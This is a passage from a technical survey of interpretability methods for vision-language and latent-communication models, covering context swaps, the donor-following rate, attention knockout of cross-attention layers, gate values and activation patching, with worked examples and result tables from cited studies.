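Donors should also resemble the original context in ways unrelated to the answer. Zhang and Emu matched donors for length and averaged results over four donors per example, so that no result depended on a single unusual pairing. The closest match is a context that differs in one relevant fact. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two kinds of donor: an image edited so that the answer to the same question changes, and an unrelated image to measure general disruption. At the other extreme, the experiments on Interlat,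 a system that passes hidden states between agents, used donors from a different task.

### The donor-following rate

Accuracy after a swap shows how often the model abandons the right answer, but not what it says instead. The donor-following rate is the share of examples in which the model gives the donor's answer. Let $a_i$ be the correct answer for example $i$, and $\hat{y}(x_i, z_{\pi(i)})$ the model's answer to text $x_i$ with the donor's context. Over $N$ examples whose donors have a different answer, the rate is

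$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i, z_{\pi(i)}) = a_{\pi(i)}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly with their own context. After a swap with different-answer donors, they respond as follows:

| Answer after the swap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The original correct answer | 20 | 20 |
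| The donor's answer | 70 | 5 |
| Something else | 10 | 75 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 20% in both cases, but the donor-following rate is 70% for A and 5% for B. Before the swap, A gave only 20 wrong answers, so at most 20 of its answers could have matched the donor's. The swap therefore moved at least 50 answers to the one the new context supports, so the content steers A's answers. B is sensitive to the swap, but its answers don't move towards anything in the donor's context. It might answer from the text alone when the context fits the question and break down when it doesn't. Swapping in donors with the same answer would test this. If B's accuracy still fell to 20%, the mismatch between context and question would be the likely cause.

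If 70% of answers match the donor's after a swap, that is impressive only if the donor's answer was rare before it. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) swaps the cached keys and values of images in vision-language models. At one stage of generation, the donor's answer also appeared without a swap, so the paper reports the increase over that rate. Cheng and colleagues used a different baseline. They gave the sender a list matching four invented names to code words, then asked the receiver, which never saw the list, who had a given word. With the correct cache, an 8-billion-parameter receiver answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With another example's cache, 64–65% of its answers matched the donor's, compared with 21–23% when the cache held a list that couldn't be used to answer the question.

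The same distinction applies to swaps of internal activations. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), the strongest such swap moved 98.7% of predictions off the original answer and 90.1% onto the donor's.

### Swapping a model's visual scratch work

In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied both injection and swaps to models that generate latent vectors before answering a question about an image. The vectors are injected inline, between two learned markers. The researchers tested six versions of a Qwen vision-language model, trained by three methods. Developers usually assume that such vectors store visual evidence, and the researchers designed one method, MVH, to favour that assumption by training each vector towards a summary of the image or a detail relevant to the question.

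To test whether latent vectors can replace the image, Guo and colleagues recorded the vectors that an MVH model produced with the image in view, then blanked the image and put the vectors back. Accuracy was 0.845 with the image, 0.228 (13 of 57 questions) with a blank image and no vectors, and 0.276 (16 of 58) with a blank image and the injected vectors. The vectors therefore recovered 7.8% of the lost accuracy. The 95% interval for the recovery runs from −15% to 29%, so the true value could be zero or more than a quarter, and they treat the result as supporting evidence only. Because the blank-image run had no latent vectors, even a reliable gain could have come from the presence of vectors rather than from their content. Injecting another image's vectors would have been a useful control.

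The swap test used four donors: the example itself, an example with the same answer letter, one with a different letter, and a random one. The team replaced the vectors' hidden states with the donor's at an early, middle or late layer. On 57 questions, self-swaps at the middle layer changed the score by at most one question, and swaps with other donors changed it by at most five. Across four benchmarks, the models gave the donor's answer 5.3% to 12.7% of the time.

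Guo and colleagues compare these rates with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but a model that ignores the donor wouldn't be guessing. If it gets 70% of the questions right and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it will pick the donor's letter 10% of the time. The observed rates are close to this, which suggests that the donors had little influence.

Three features of the design limit what this null result can show:

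- The image stayed in view, so the models could answer correctly without the vectors.
- The donor's answer was an option letter, which can stand for different things in different questions. A vector that stored "the umbrella is red" would give the model no reason to choose B in a question about a dog.
- A swap at one layer leaves the original states at earlier layers, where later positions can still read them, and the layers after it can refill the swapped positions from the image.

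In pure cross-attention, swapping $z$ itself avoids the last problem, so a null result there would be stronger.

The markers may explain the models' gains if the stored content doesn't. For five of the six versions, the team looked at the questions that the model could answer only with its latent vectors and markers. With the vectors removed but the markers kept, the models still solved 78% to 100% of these questions on average. In two versions, zeroing the markers instead cut average accuracy by 0.59 and 0.65. Those models had apparently learned to use the markers as a signal, regardless of what the vectors between them contained.

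*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar swap of latent states between an original input and an edited version of it. Only two of 2,430 answers changed. The input receiving the states kept its own question, so this result doesn't establish what the states contained either.

### Withholding the question

Lin, Shu and colleagues (2026) removed one of these alternative routes in *LIFE-VLR* by withholding the question. Their model, LVR-3B, takes an image and a question and generates four latent vectors, which it then reads inline. The team saved the vectors, started a fresh run with only the image, the vectors and a generic instruction to answer, and scored the output against the answer to the original question. The donor vectors were ones the model had generated for another question about the same image.

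They also trained a small adapter, a network that transforms the saved vectors before the frozen model reads them. They trained one version on correctly paired examples and another with the vectors shuffled across the training examples, so the second had the same amount of training but couldn't learn how the vectors relate to the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent on 512 questions, with the adapter scores averaged over three training runs.

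| Model input | Reader | Right vectors | Wrong-question vectors | No vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | No adapter | 17.38 | 13.09 | 0.59 |
| Image only | Paired adapter | 26.17 | 19.60 | 0.59 |
| Image only | Shuffled adapter | 18.03 | 16.80 | 0.59 |
| Image and question | No adapter | 46.88 | 45.51 | 47.66 |
| Image and question | Paired adapter | 51.43 | 50.78 | 47.66 |
| Image and question | Shuffled adapter | 49.48 | 49.48 | 47.66 |

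When the model wasn't given the question, the paired adapter did 6.6 points better with the right vectors than with vectors from the wrong question. The gap for the shuffled adapter was only 1.2 points. The vectors must therefore contain some information about the question, and the model can learn to use more of it than it does by default. Most of the improvement over having no vectors doesn't depend on the vectors matching the question, since vectors from the wrong question raised accuracy from 0.59% to 19.60%. Part of that increase may be due to answer format, because scoring requires an exact match and a model with neither the question nor any vectors has little to indicate what kind of answer is wanted.

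When the image and question were both available, however, the paired adapter scored 51.43% with the right vectors and 50.78% with the wrong ones, a difference of about three questions in 512. The model with no vectors scored 47.66%, so the adapter gained 3.8 points, and 3.1 of those points remained after the swap. Someone who saw only the 3.8-point gain could easily have credited it to reasoning about the question in latent space.

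This swap holds the image fixed, so it tests only the part of the content that depends on the question. The wrong-question vectors could still have supplied useful visual information. In a separate experiment without the adapter, Lin and colleagues took vectors from a different image and rescaled them to the usual length. They filled eight latent positions with copies of a single vector and left the image and question visible to the model. Accuracy was 50.8% with the example's own first vector and 48.8% with either another image's vector or a fixed random vector. The gap of ten questions suggests that the matching content helped a little. These results are all for inline vectors, but combining paired and shuffled training would work equally well for cross-attention layers.

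### Messages that carry the missing fact

In the experiments on visual scratch work, the image was nearly always available as another source of information. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the information between two models, so the receiver has to get part of it from a latent message. Both are diffusion language models, which start from masked text and revise it over several passes. The sender compresses its hidden state into four vectors of 128 numbers each. In the smaller model, Tiny-A2D, a gated connection adds the decoded message to the receiver's hidden state. In the larger one, Dream-7B, the message becomes four extra positions at the start of the input. Neither method is cross-attention, though the first resembles it in having a gate. The language models stay frozen, and only the communication modules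 are trained.

The team kept the receiver's input fixed and gave the receiver the right message, a message from an example with a different answer, or no message. They tried this on three tasks. In the first, the models had to follow a chain of two to four lookup facts split between them. In the second, one model was told which of ten slots it needed and the other had the table of codes, so they had to exchange a query and a reply. The third, QASC, consists of eight-option science questions that depend on two facts, and each model received one. The table gives the receiver's accuracy in percent.

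| Task | No message | Right message | Wrong example's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains (Tiny-A2D) | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 |
| Query and reply (Dream-7B) | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| QASC (Dream-7B) | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 |

The lookup task is especially well designed. Its 2,000 test examples form pairs in which the receiver's own input is identical, but one fact on the sender's side differs and changes the correct answer. A receiver that ignored the message would treat both members of a pair alike, so on average it couldn't get more than half of the examples right. The actual receiver gets 72.9% right when given the correct message, which is already evidence that its answers depend on the message's content.

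When the researchers replaced the sender's fact, 89.4% of the answers changed and 72.9% matched the new fact. The second figure equals the accuracy with the right message because replacing the fact turns one member of a pair into the other, so matching the new fact is the same as answering the other member correctly. In the query-and-reply task, all the answers matched the substituted fact. A wrong message in that task led the receiver to a specific wrong code, which explains why it did worse than no message.

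On QASC, the model scored 34 points higher with the right message than with the wrong one, a difference Gazzaev and colleagues call the content effect. Compared with no message, the right message raised the score by only 8.2 points, while the wrong one lowered it by 25.8. The content matters, but the 34-point difference overstates how much the right message helps.

The QASC result also doesn't show what the message contains. The sender receives the question and the options as well as its own fact, and its training rewarded messages from which a classifier could read the answer label. A message might therefore push the receiver toward one option, which would help if that option were right and hurt if it were wrong, even if the receiver never combined the two facts. A single message sent just before the answer raised accuracy to 87.8%, compared with 80.8% for four rounds of exchange. By then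 the sender has finished processing its own evidence, so this result is equally compatible with the message conveying the sender's choice of option or a clearer version of its fact.

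## Blocking the cross-attention layers

An experimenter can leave the context vectors intact and block the cross-attention layers that bring them into the model's processing of the text. These layers are separate components, so the experimenter can block some and leave others open to find out where in the network the context matters.

### Closing a gate or skipping a layer

The simplest way to block a layer is to set its gate $a$ to zero, as it is at the start of Flamingo's training. The attention step then reduces to $h' = h$.

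The feed-forward step after the attention may need separate treatment. In the code for one Flamingo-type model on Hugging Face, this step has its own gate. Closing only the attention gate blocks the context but keeps the feed-forward step, which has been trained on the task and can improve answers using the text alone. Skipping the whole added layer removes both. Suppose accuracy is 80% normally, 60% with the attention gates closed and 50% with the added layers skipped. Someone who ran only the last test would attribute the whole 30-point loss to the missing context, when 10 points came from losing the feed-forward steps.

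The same code also turns off both steps when the input has no image. A run without an image is identical to a run that skips every added layer, so it has the same problem.

### Blocking selected links

Attention knockout blocks chosen links between positions. The experimenter adds a mask $M$ to the attention scores $s$ before the softmax, with $M_{ij} = -\infty$ where text position $i$ must not read context vector $j$, and $M_{ij} = 0$ elsewhere. The attention weights become

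$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik} + M_{ik}}}$$

Setting a link's score to $-\infty$ before the softmax gives it zero weight, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$, and the softmax redistributes that weight among the remaining links. If three context vectors have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.67 and 0.33. A change in the answer could therefore come from losing the first vector or from the extra weight on the others. In an inline model, some of the redistributed weight goes to the words. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids the redistribution but shrinks the layer's total output.

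Blocking every link in a pure cross-attention layer makes the softmax undefined, because all its terms are zero and each weight becomes $0/0$. Programmers often use a very large negative number instead of minus infinity. All the scores are then equal, so the softmax gives each of the $n$ context vectors a weight of $1/n$, and the layer adds the average of their values to the text. This can be worse than an undefined result, because the experimenter would believe the path was blocked while the model was still receiving a summary of the image.

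The correct way to block a layer is to set its attention output to zero. Existing code already has to do this in some cases. In Flamingo, each text position attends only to the last image before it, so text before the first image has nothing to attend to. A Flamingo-type implementation on Hugging Face sets the attention weights of such text to zero after the softmax. The code for Llama 3.2 Vision in vLLM, a program for running language models, multiplies the attention output of fully blocked positions by a mask before applying the gate. An inline model doesn't need this step as long as each position can still attend to itself or to other words.

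The timing of a knockout also matters. The knockout in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* leaves in place all the keys and values computed before it begins. If a knockout starts only when the model begins its answer, the hidden states of the question may already contain information from the image, which the model can still use through self-attention. The same would happen in a cross-attention model, so a full test has to block the cross-attention layers from the first token of the prompt.

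### The middle layers of Llama-3.2-Vision

Palacios and colleagues blocked cross-attention layers in Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, an open model from Meta with one such layer after every fourth self-attention layer. Multimodal training updated only the visual parts and left the language model's weights unchanged. Without retraining the model, they first turned off all the cross-attention layers outside one range of the network, then turned off only those inside it. The table shows the results as a percentage of the full model's score, on up to 5,000 questions per benchmark.

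| Cross-attention layers kept | Multiple choice | Open-ended | CV-Bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10 to 65 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| All except 10 to 65 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Layers 15 to 65 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| All except 15 to 65 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

The overall figure averages seven benchmarks: four multiple-choice sets, two open-ended ones and CV-Bench, which tests spatial understanding. The last row lacks the two MMBench sets, so its average covers only five benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the 39.5% above it.

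The number of layers doesn't explain the gap. The model's 20 cross-attention layers are spread evenly over its 100 layers, so the range from 15 to 65 should contain ten of them and leave ten outside.

The 39.5% is relative to the full model's score, and a model would score above zero even without an image, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model's ability to use images the outer layers preserve. There are no image-free scores for the 90B model, but on the same seven benchmarks, six of the seven inline models keep between 45% and 52% of their scores, on average, with no image. (The seventh, Cambrian-8B, had the formatting problem on CV-Bench described earlier.) If the 90B model would keep a similar share, the outer layers alone gave it no useful visual information and may even have disrupted its answers.

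Turning off the outer layers might have produced the 103.5% by improving the format of the model's answers, without improving its use of the image. The gain over the full model comes entirely from the multiple-choice tasks, where answer format can affect the score. The full model scored 0 on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, so the scoring may not have suited its answers.

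The central result holds despite both problems. The middle layers alone were enough for roughly full performance, and without them the model did no better than expected without an image. Their advantage was also larger on benchmarks whose questions other models could not answer without the image, which suggests that they matter because of the visual information and not only because of their effect on the text.

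The experiment cannot show what information these layers carry, because blocking them removes information about the objects in the picture, their colours and their positions all at once, along with any constant signal that later layers depend on. A swap with only the middle layers open could narrow this down. The result is also specific to the tasks tested, which did not include captioning or reading charts.

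### Knockout and skipping in inline models

Palacios and colleagues tested inline models in two ways. In the knockout test, they blocked the text from attending to the image positions in chosen layers. In layer skipping, they also copied the image vectors past those layers unchanged, so the model could not process them there. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is the full model and 0 is the model with the image removed from every layer. A score of 0.4 on this scale would mean the model really uses the image, whereas 39.5% on the different scale used for the 90B model probably does not.

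LLaVA-7B, OneVision-4B and InternVL2-8B all kept more than 90% of their performance without their first six layers. Performance fell to chance only when about half the network was skipped. Skipping five layers at a time caused the largest drops around layer 8 in LLaVA, 12 in InternVL2 and 16 in OneVision, and had little effect at the very beginning or end of the network. The middle of the network therefore matters most in both kinds of model.

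In layers 6 to 12 of OneVision-4B, blocking the text's access to the image did not hurt performance, but skipping the processing of the image vectors hurt it a lot. The model was apparently still processing the image in these layers, before information from it reached the text. This finding can't apply to pure cross-attention, where the encoder finishes processing the image before the language model receives it.

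Updating the image vectors may not be essential in inline models either. In *ViCA* (2026), blocking all the attention that updates these vectors hurt an inline model less than blocking the text's attention to the image. The researchers then retrained the model without those updates and report no significant loss of performance. The resulting inline model handles images much as a cross-attention model does.

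Knockout can also trace the route that information takes through the text. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) tested four inline LLaVA models on six types of question about photographs. The models answered almost all of the chosen questions correctly. The researchers blocked attention links in windows of nine layers and recorded the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers.

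- Stopping the question from attending to the image cut the probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers. A second drop came near layer 10. It averaged about 21% for four of the question types and was smaller for the other two.
- Stopping the last position, where the answer begins, from attending to the question cut the probability by up to about 30%, mostly in the middle layers.
- Stopping the last position from attending directly to the image had almost no effect.

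They then divided the image patches into those showing the objects named in the question and the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the model first transfers a general impression of the image to the question, then adds details of the relevant objects, and finally passes the combined information to the last position.

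The large early drop seems to conflict with the finding that LLaVA-7B can do without the image in its first six layers. The difference in measures may explain much of this. If the probability of the right answer falls by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36, that answer can still be the most likely one, in which case accuracy doesn't change. The 7B model also showed less of the early flow than the 13B model.

In a cross-attention model, the question's positions could likewise take in image information at the added layers, and self-attention could then pass it to the answer. An experimenter could test this by blocking the cross-attention layers only for the question's positions, then only for the last position and the answer. The numbers from LLaVA can't be used to predict the outcome, because the two kinds of model allow access to the image at different depths. *From Vision to Language* (2026) also blocks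 links in the opposite direction, from text to image positions, as a control on two inline models, but pure cross-attention has no such links.

A large drop in accuracy after blocking a path is good evidence that the model needs that path, but a small drop is poor evidence that the model doesn't normally use it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, blocked links in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, another inline model. On natural photographs, stopping the text before the last position from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 34.9 points on questions about how two objects are arranged, but by only 2.7 points on naming an object. Stopping the last position from attending to the image lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any task. However, when Salazar's group patched activations instead of blocking links, they found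 that the model normally names objects by this direct path from the image to the last position, and can switch to the path through the earlier text when the direct path is blocked.

### What gate values add

A gate at zero closes the path, so a gate near zero might seem to show that the model has nearly closed it by itself. In *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021) built translation models to make this visible. One, Gated Fusion, translated English photo captions with the photo as extra input. It summarised each photo in a single vector and, without cross-attention, added that vector to each word's representation, scaled by gates between 0 and 1. The model computed these gates from the photo and the text, so unlike Flamingo's, they varied with the input.

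On the main English–German test set, the average gate after training was $4.5 \times 10^{-21}$, so the photos had essentially no effect on the translations. Yet the model scored 41.96 BLEU, compared with 41.02 for the same network trained on text alone. When Wu's team trained it with random vectors in place of the photos, it scored 41.53. Across three models, two target languages and three test sets, photos beat random vectors in ten of the 18 comparisons and lost the other eight.

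Their explanation is that the extra input acted as a regulariser, a disturbance during training that makes a network less likely to memorise its examples. The gates began at around 0.5 and closed as training continued, which fits this explanation. Regularisation is another way that adding an image path can improve a model that doesn't use it.

The gates were less informative when they were open. Wu's team hid the words for visible things, about 45% of the words, from the models, leaving gaps that a photo could help to fill. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, had already found that translation models use images when part of the source text is missing. The table gives the results for Gated Fusion and for RMMT, a model that retrieves related photos from a collection. The text-only network scored 11.39.

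| Model and input | BLEU | Average gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gated Fusion, photos | 14.79 | 0.047 |
| Gated Fusion, noise | 11.40 | 0.032 |
| RMMT, photos | 16.67 | 0.011 |
| RMMT, noise | 12.08 | 0.010 |

The gates were nearly as large for noise as for photos, although only the photos helped much. RMMT also gained more from photos than Gated Fusion did, even though RMMT's gates were less than a quarter of the size.

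A gate's value also depends on where it started. *Scalable and Accurate Self-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning* (2023) describes video-captioning networks with Flamingo-style gates, some starting at 0 and others at about 0.8. Fine-tuning on a small dataset moved the gates by less than 0.05 in both cases. Starting with the gates open reduced the gap between a network without multimodal pretraining and a pretrained one from 20.8 to 5.3 points on a captioning score. A small gate may therefore mean only that training was too short to open it. A more useful measure would compare the size of the gated update with the size of the hidden state it is added to, although a large update could still be the same for every image.

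### What attention patterns add

Attention maps can suggest which links to block. In *Unveiling Effective In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that attention in two Flamingo-type models concentrates on a few text positions, such as image placeholders, closing full stops and the separators between examples. Blocking those positions would test whether they carry information from the images.

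In *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied attention maps and then intervened on the model. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B receives 1,601 vectors for a small image and up to 6,404 for a large one. The team found that the same few image positions received most of the attention whatever the word, and that this pattern hardly changed between cross-attention layers. A heat map for a single word in this model is therefore a poor guide to what that word refers to.

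They then used the weights in the first cross-attention layer to choose which vectors to keep. Each attention head in that layer selected the positions that received the most attention from the whole text, and the later layers received only vectors that at least one head had selected. They wanted to save memory and time, but the method also tests how much of the context the model needs. The table gives the 11B model's scores on two visual question-answering benchmarks, with the share of vectors kept in brackets.

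| Vectors passed to later layers | SEED-Bench | MMVP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 46.7 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.1 (52%) | 47.3 (47%) |
| Chosen by attention | 62.3 (14%) | 33.0 (14%) |
| Every other vector | 71.8 (50%) | 46.0 (50%) |
| Random half | 67.0 (50%) | 44.7 (50%) |

Removing half of the context vectors barely lowered the model's scores, probably because neighbouring vectors contain much the same information. Bypass is a less likely explanation, since a model that ignored the image would not have dropped by 10 points on SEED-Bench and nearly 14 on MMVP when only 14% of the vectors were kept. Keeping every other vector worked nearly as well as choosing by attention, which also fits redundancy and suggests that high attention weights are only a slightly better guide than even spacing to which vectors the model needs. The first cross-attention layer still received the whole image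 in every run, so the later layers may have needed fewer vectors partly because of what that layer had already added to the text.

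## Tracing the effect with activation patching

A swap changes the context for every cross-attention layer at once. Activation patching can change it for a single layer by replacing that layer's output with its output from a run with a different context. This shows where in the network the swap's effect comes from.

### Patching a cross-attention layer

Suppose a model is asked whether there is fluid around the lungs, and it answers "yes" for X-ray A and "no" for X-ray B. Let $u_\ell$ be the gated update that the attention step of cross-attention layer $\ell$ adds to the text's hidden states, with one row for each text position. The test has four steps:

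1. Run the model with A and store $u_\ell$ at every cross-attention layer. Record the logits of "yes" and "no" (a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before the softmax turns scores into probabilities). This is the clean run.
2. Run the same text with B and record the same two logits. Researchers call this the corrupted run, although B may be a perfectly ordinary X-ray.
3. Run the text with B again, but at one layer overwrite the update with the one stored from A. Everything after that point, including the feed-forward step, computes as usual.
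4. Record the logits, then repeat for each of the other cross-attention layers.

The identity check here is to copy B's own update into the run with B.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that patching needs a full extra run for every layer and position tested. If the experimenter copies all the text positions together, a model with eight cross-attention layers needs only eight extra runs per pair of X-rays. Copying is also easier than in an inline model, because the cross-attention update has the same number of rows however many context vectors there are. A small image can therefore supply the update for a large one. In an inline model, images of different sizes give sequences of different lengths, so their positions don't match.

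The stored update may include some of A's influence from earlier cross-attention layers, because layer $\ell$ computed its queries from hidden states that those layers had already changed. To isolate what a later layer itself reads, the experimenter can give that layer A's context vectors and leave its queries as they are in the run with B. At the first cross-attention layer the two methods give the same result, because nothing from either X-ray has reached the text yet.

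### The recovery score

Let $LD$ be the logit of A's answer minus the logit of B's answer. The recovery score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2.5 after the patch, then

$$R = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75.$$

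A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the full preference for A's answer. Scores can fall outside this range, and the scores of different layers don't have to add up to 1, because layers interact.

The same patch can look stronger or weaker on another scale. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 92% after the patch, so the patch closes 93% of the gap in probability. A weaker patch that moved the logit difference from −2 to −0.5 would have a recovery score of 0.25, but the model would still answer "no", so counting changed answers would show no effect.

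*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses the logit difference to measure the effect of patching, Salazar and colleagues use the probability of the donor's answer, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) counts changed answers. Because these scales differ, the results can't be compared directly.

If the model ignores the context, the clean and corrupted runs are identical and the score is $0/0$. If it barely uses the context, the denominator is tiny and the score is unstable. Salazar's group and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) therefore keep only pairs in which the model answers correctly with both images and the two answers differ. The answers in those pairs are already known to depend on the image, so patching can show where the effect arises but not how often the model ignores its context. For this reason, a study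 should report how many pairs it discarded.

### Restoring and damaging

The procedure above copies an update from the clean run into the corrupted one. If this restores the original answer, the update was sufficient to produce it, given the rest of the corrupted run. An experimenter can also replace an update in the clean run with the one from the corrupted run. If the answer is lost, the clean update was necessary.

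The two directions of patching can give different results. Suppose the corrupted context is noise, and two layers each supply the same finding, but the model needs only one copy. Restoring either layer recovers the answer, but damaging either one has no effect because the other copy remains. Now suppose each layer supplies half of the evidence and the model needs both halves. Damaging either layer destroys the answer, but restoring only one has no effect. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't matter.

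When both contexts are real, every patch removes one finding and adds another. In inline models, *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) copies states from a run with an edited image into a run with the original image. If the answer changes to fit the edit, the edited states were sufficient for the new answer and, equivalently, the original states were necessary for the old one. Testing the effect of only removing a finding requires a neutral context, which brings back the problems with noise and zeros described earlier.

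### BLIP and its cross-attention heads

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) patched cross-attention in BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. BLIP's text encoder reads the question and takes in the image through cross-attention, and a separate decoder then writes the answer. The patches therefore changed how BLIP encoded the question, whereas in a Flamingo-type model they would act inside the language model that writes the answer. The paper also patched LLaVA-1.5-7B, an inline model, for comparison.

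Earlier work on BLIP had made corrupted runs by adding Gaussian noise to the image vectors. Golovanevsky's group replaced the noise with pairs of images that differ in one meaningful property, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. The question offered both answers, and in BLIP the team patched the position of the correct one. They did this for objects and actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions. They also tried keeping the image and replacing the two options in the question.

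The choice of corruption changed the result. Only the last feed-forward layers seemed to matter with noise, but the early and middle ones also seemed to matter with image pairs. Pairs made by editing an image with Stable Diffusion gave much the same pattern as the other image pairs. The team prefer image pairs partly because the results agree with those from changing the words and with earlier findings about middle layers. That agreement is suggestive, but nobody knows which layers actually matter in BLIP. A better reason is that a photograph of a goat, unlike noise, is a normal input. *V-SEAM* (2025) likewise edits an attribute, an object or a relation in the image before patching.

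The team patched each attention head individually and found three cross-attention heads in BLIP with unusually large effects in all three datasets.

| BLIP head | Large effect when | Where its attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | the image or the words change | to the object that the answer names |
| Layer 5, head 3 | the image changes | mostly away from that object |
| Layer 0, head 11 | the words change | evenly over the image, avoiding a few uninformative patches that usually dominate |

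The first two heads are direct evidence that image content reaches BLIP's answer through cross-attention. The third head also affects the answer, but changing the image had no significant effect through it, so a cross-attention head's effect on the answer is not enough to show that the model uses the image. Because the queries come from the text, a patching effect can be attributed to the context only if both runs have the same text.

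In LLaVA, seven self-attention heads had large effects for both kinds of change, and all of them spread their attention evenly, like BLIP's third head. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads connect words to objects in the image and LLaVA's self-attention heads do not. The evidence for this contrast is weak. They inferred what each head does from its attention map, which can't establish what the head contributes. The BLIP maps show attention from the answer word in the question, but the LLaVA maps show attention from the end of the prompt, where there may be no word for a head to link to an object. The comparison also left out a dozen LLaVA heads that mattered only when the image changed.

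### Llama-3.2-Vision

Llama-3.2-Vision-11B is closer to Flamingo, with eight cross-attention layers among its 40. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) patched it and four inline models. They asked the models whether particular objects were in a picture, added strong noise to the image vectors, and restored one attention or feed-forward component at a time. They looked for components whose restoration helped the correct answer more in examples the model had answered correctly than in those where it had reported an object that wasn't there.

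In Llama, the attention step of layer 3 had the largest difference of any component, at 0.91 standard deviations. The paper identifies this layer as one of the cross-attention layers. The difference measures how well the component separates right answers from wrong ones. It isn't a recovery score, so 0.91 doesn't mean 91% of the effect.

The result is hard to trust because the same ranking puts the feed-forward step of layer 1 third, at 0.86. Eight cross-attention layers spaced evenly through 40 would be five layers apart, so the first should be layer 3. At layer 1 the text would have received nothing from the image, so its states would be the same in the clean and noisy runs and restoring them could have no effect. One possible explanation is that the noise also reached the text. Liu's group describe adding it at the positions of the visual tokens at layer 0, but this model's image vectors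 have no positions in the text sequence.

They also found that restoring the same components favoured the correct answer in examples the model had answered correctly and the wrong answer in the others. They take this as a sign that the components had come to reflect the model's expectations instead of the image. But restoring a component brings back part of the clean run, which had given the wrong answer in the examples the model got wrong, so we would expect the reversal whatever had caused the error.

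After the patching, Liu and colleagues tested 20 Llama components that seemed to promote false reports. Halving their outputs cut the rate at which the model reported absent objects from 18.4% to 4.4%, while accuracy barely changed, from 84.8% to 84.6%. If half of the questions were about objects that were in the picture, the share of those objects the model recognised fell from 88% to about 74%. The change seems to have made the model say "no" more often without making it better at using the image.

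### A repair that does not involve the image

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) reports that patching repaired 23% of LLaVA-1.5's errors and that the largest effects came from "mid-to-late cross-attention layers". But LLaVA-1.5 places image tokens inline with the text and has no cross-attention layers, so these must be ordinary self-attention components. The two layers reported as most effective, 7 and 8, are also in the first third of the network, which doesn't fit the description "mid-to-late".

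Thube asked the model whether statements about a picture were true, and it accepted 78% of the plainly false ones. Each patching trial paired two false statements about the same image, one that the model had rejected and one that it had accepted. Thube copied activations from the run with the rejected statement into the run with the accepted one, and counted the trial as a success if the answer changed from "true" to "false".

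Both runs used the same image, so the patch could not transfer a difference in image content. The runs differed in the statement and the model's verdict on it. A patch that carried only the verdict "false" would repair every error, because "false" was always the right answer. The controls with randomly chosen donors suggest that the source of the activations mattered, but not that the repaired answer relied on the image. A test of image use would keep the statement and change the image so that the statement became true.

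### Which positions to patch

In an inline model, the experimenter must also choose which positions to patch, and this choice can determine the result. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They ran each model on the blue banana, replaced its hidden states at one middle layer with states from a run on a yellow banana, and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". They patched nine models on 100 examples each. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed this way for five of the models.

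| Model | All positions | Image only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Across all nine models, patching every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers, and patching only the last position, where the answer begins, changed 0% to 1%.

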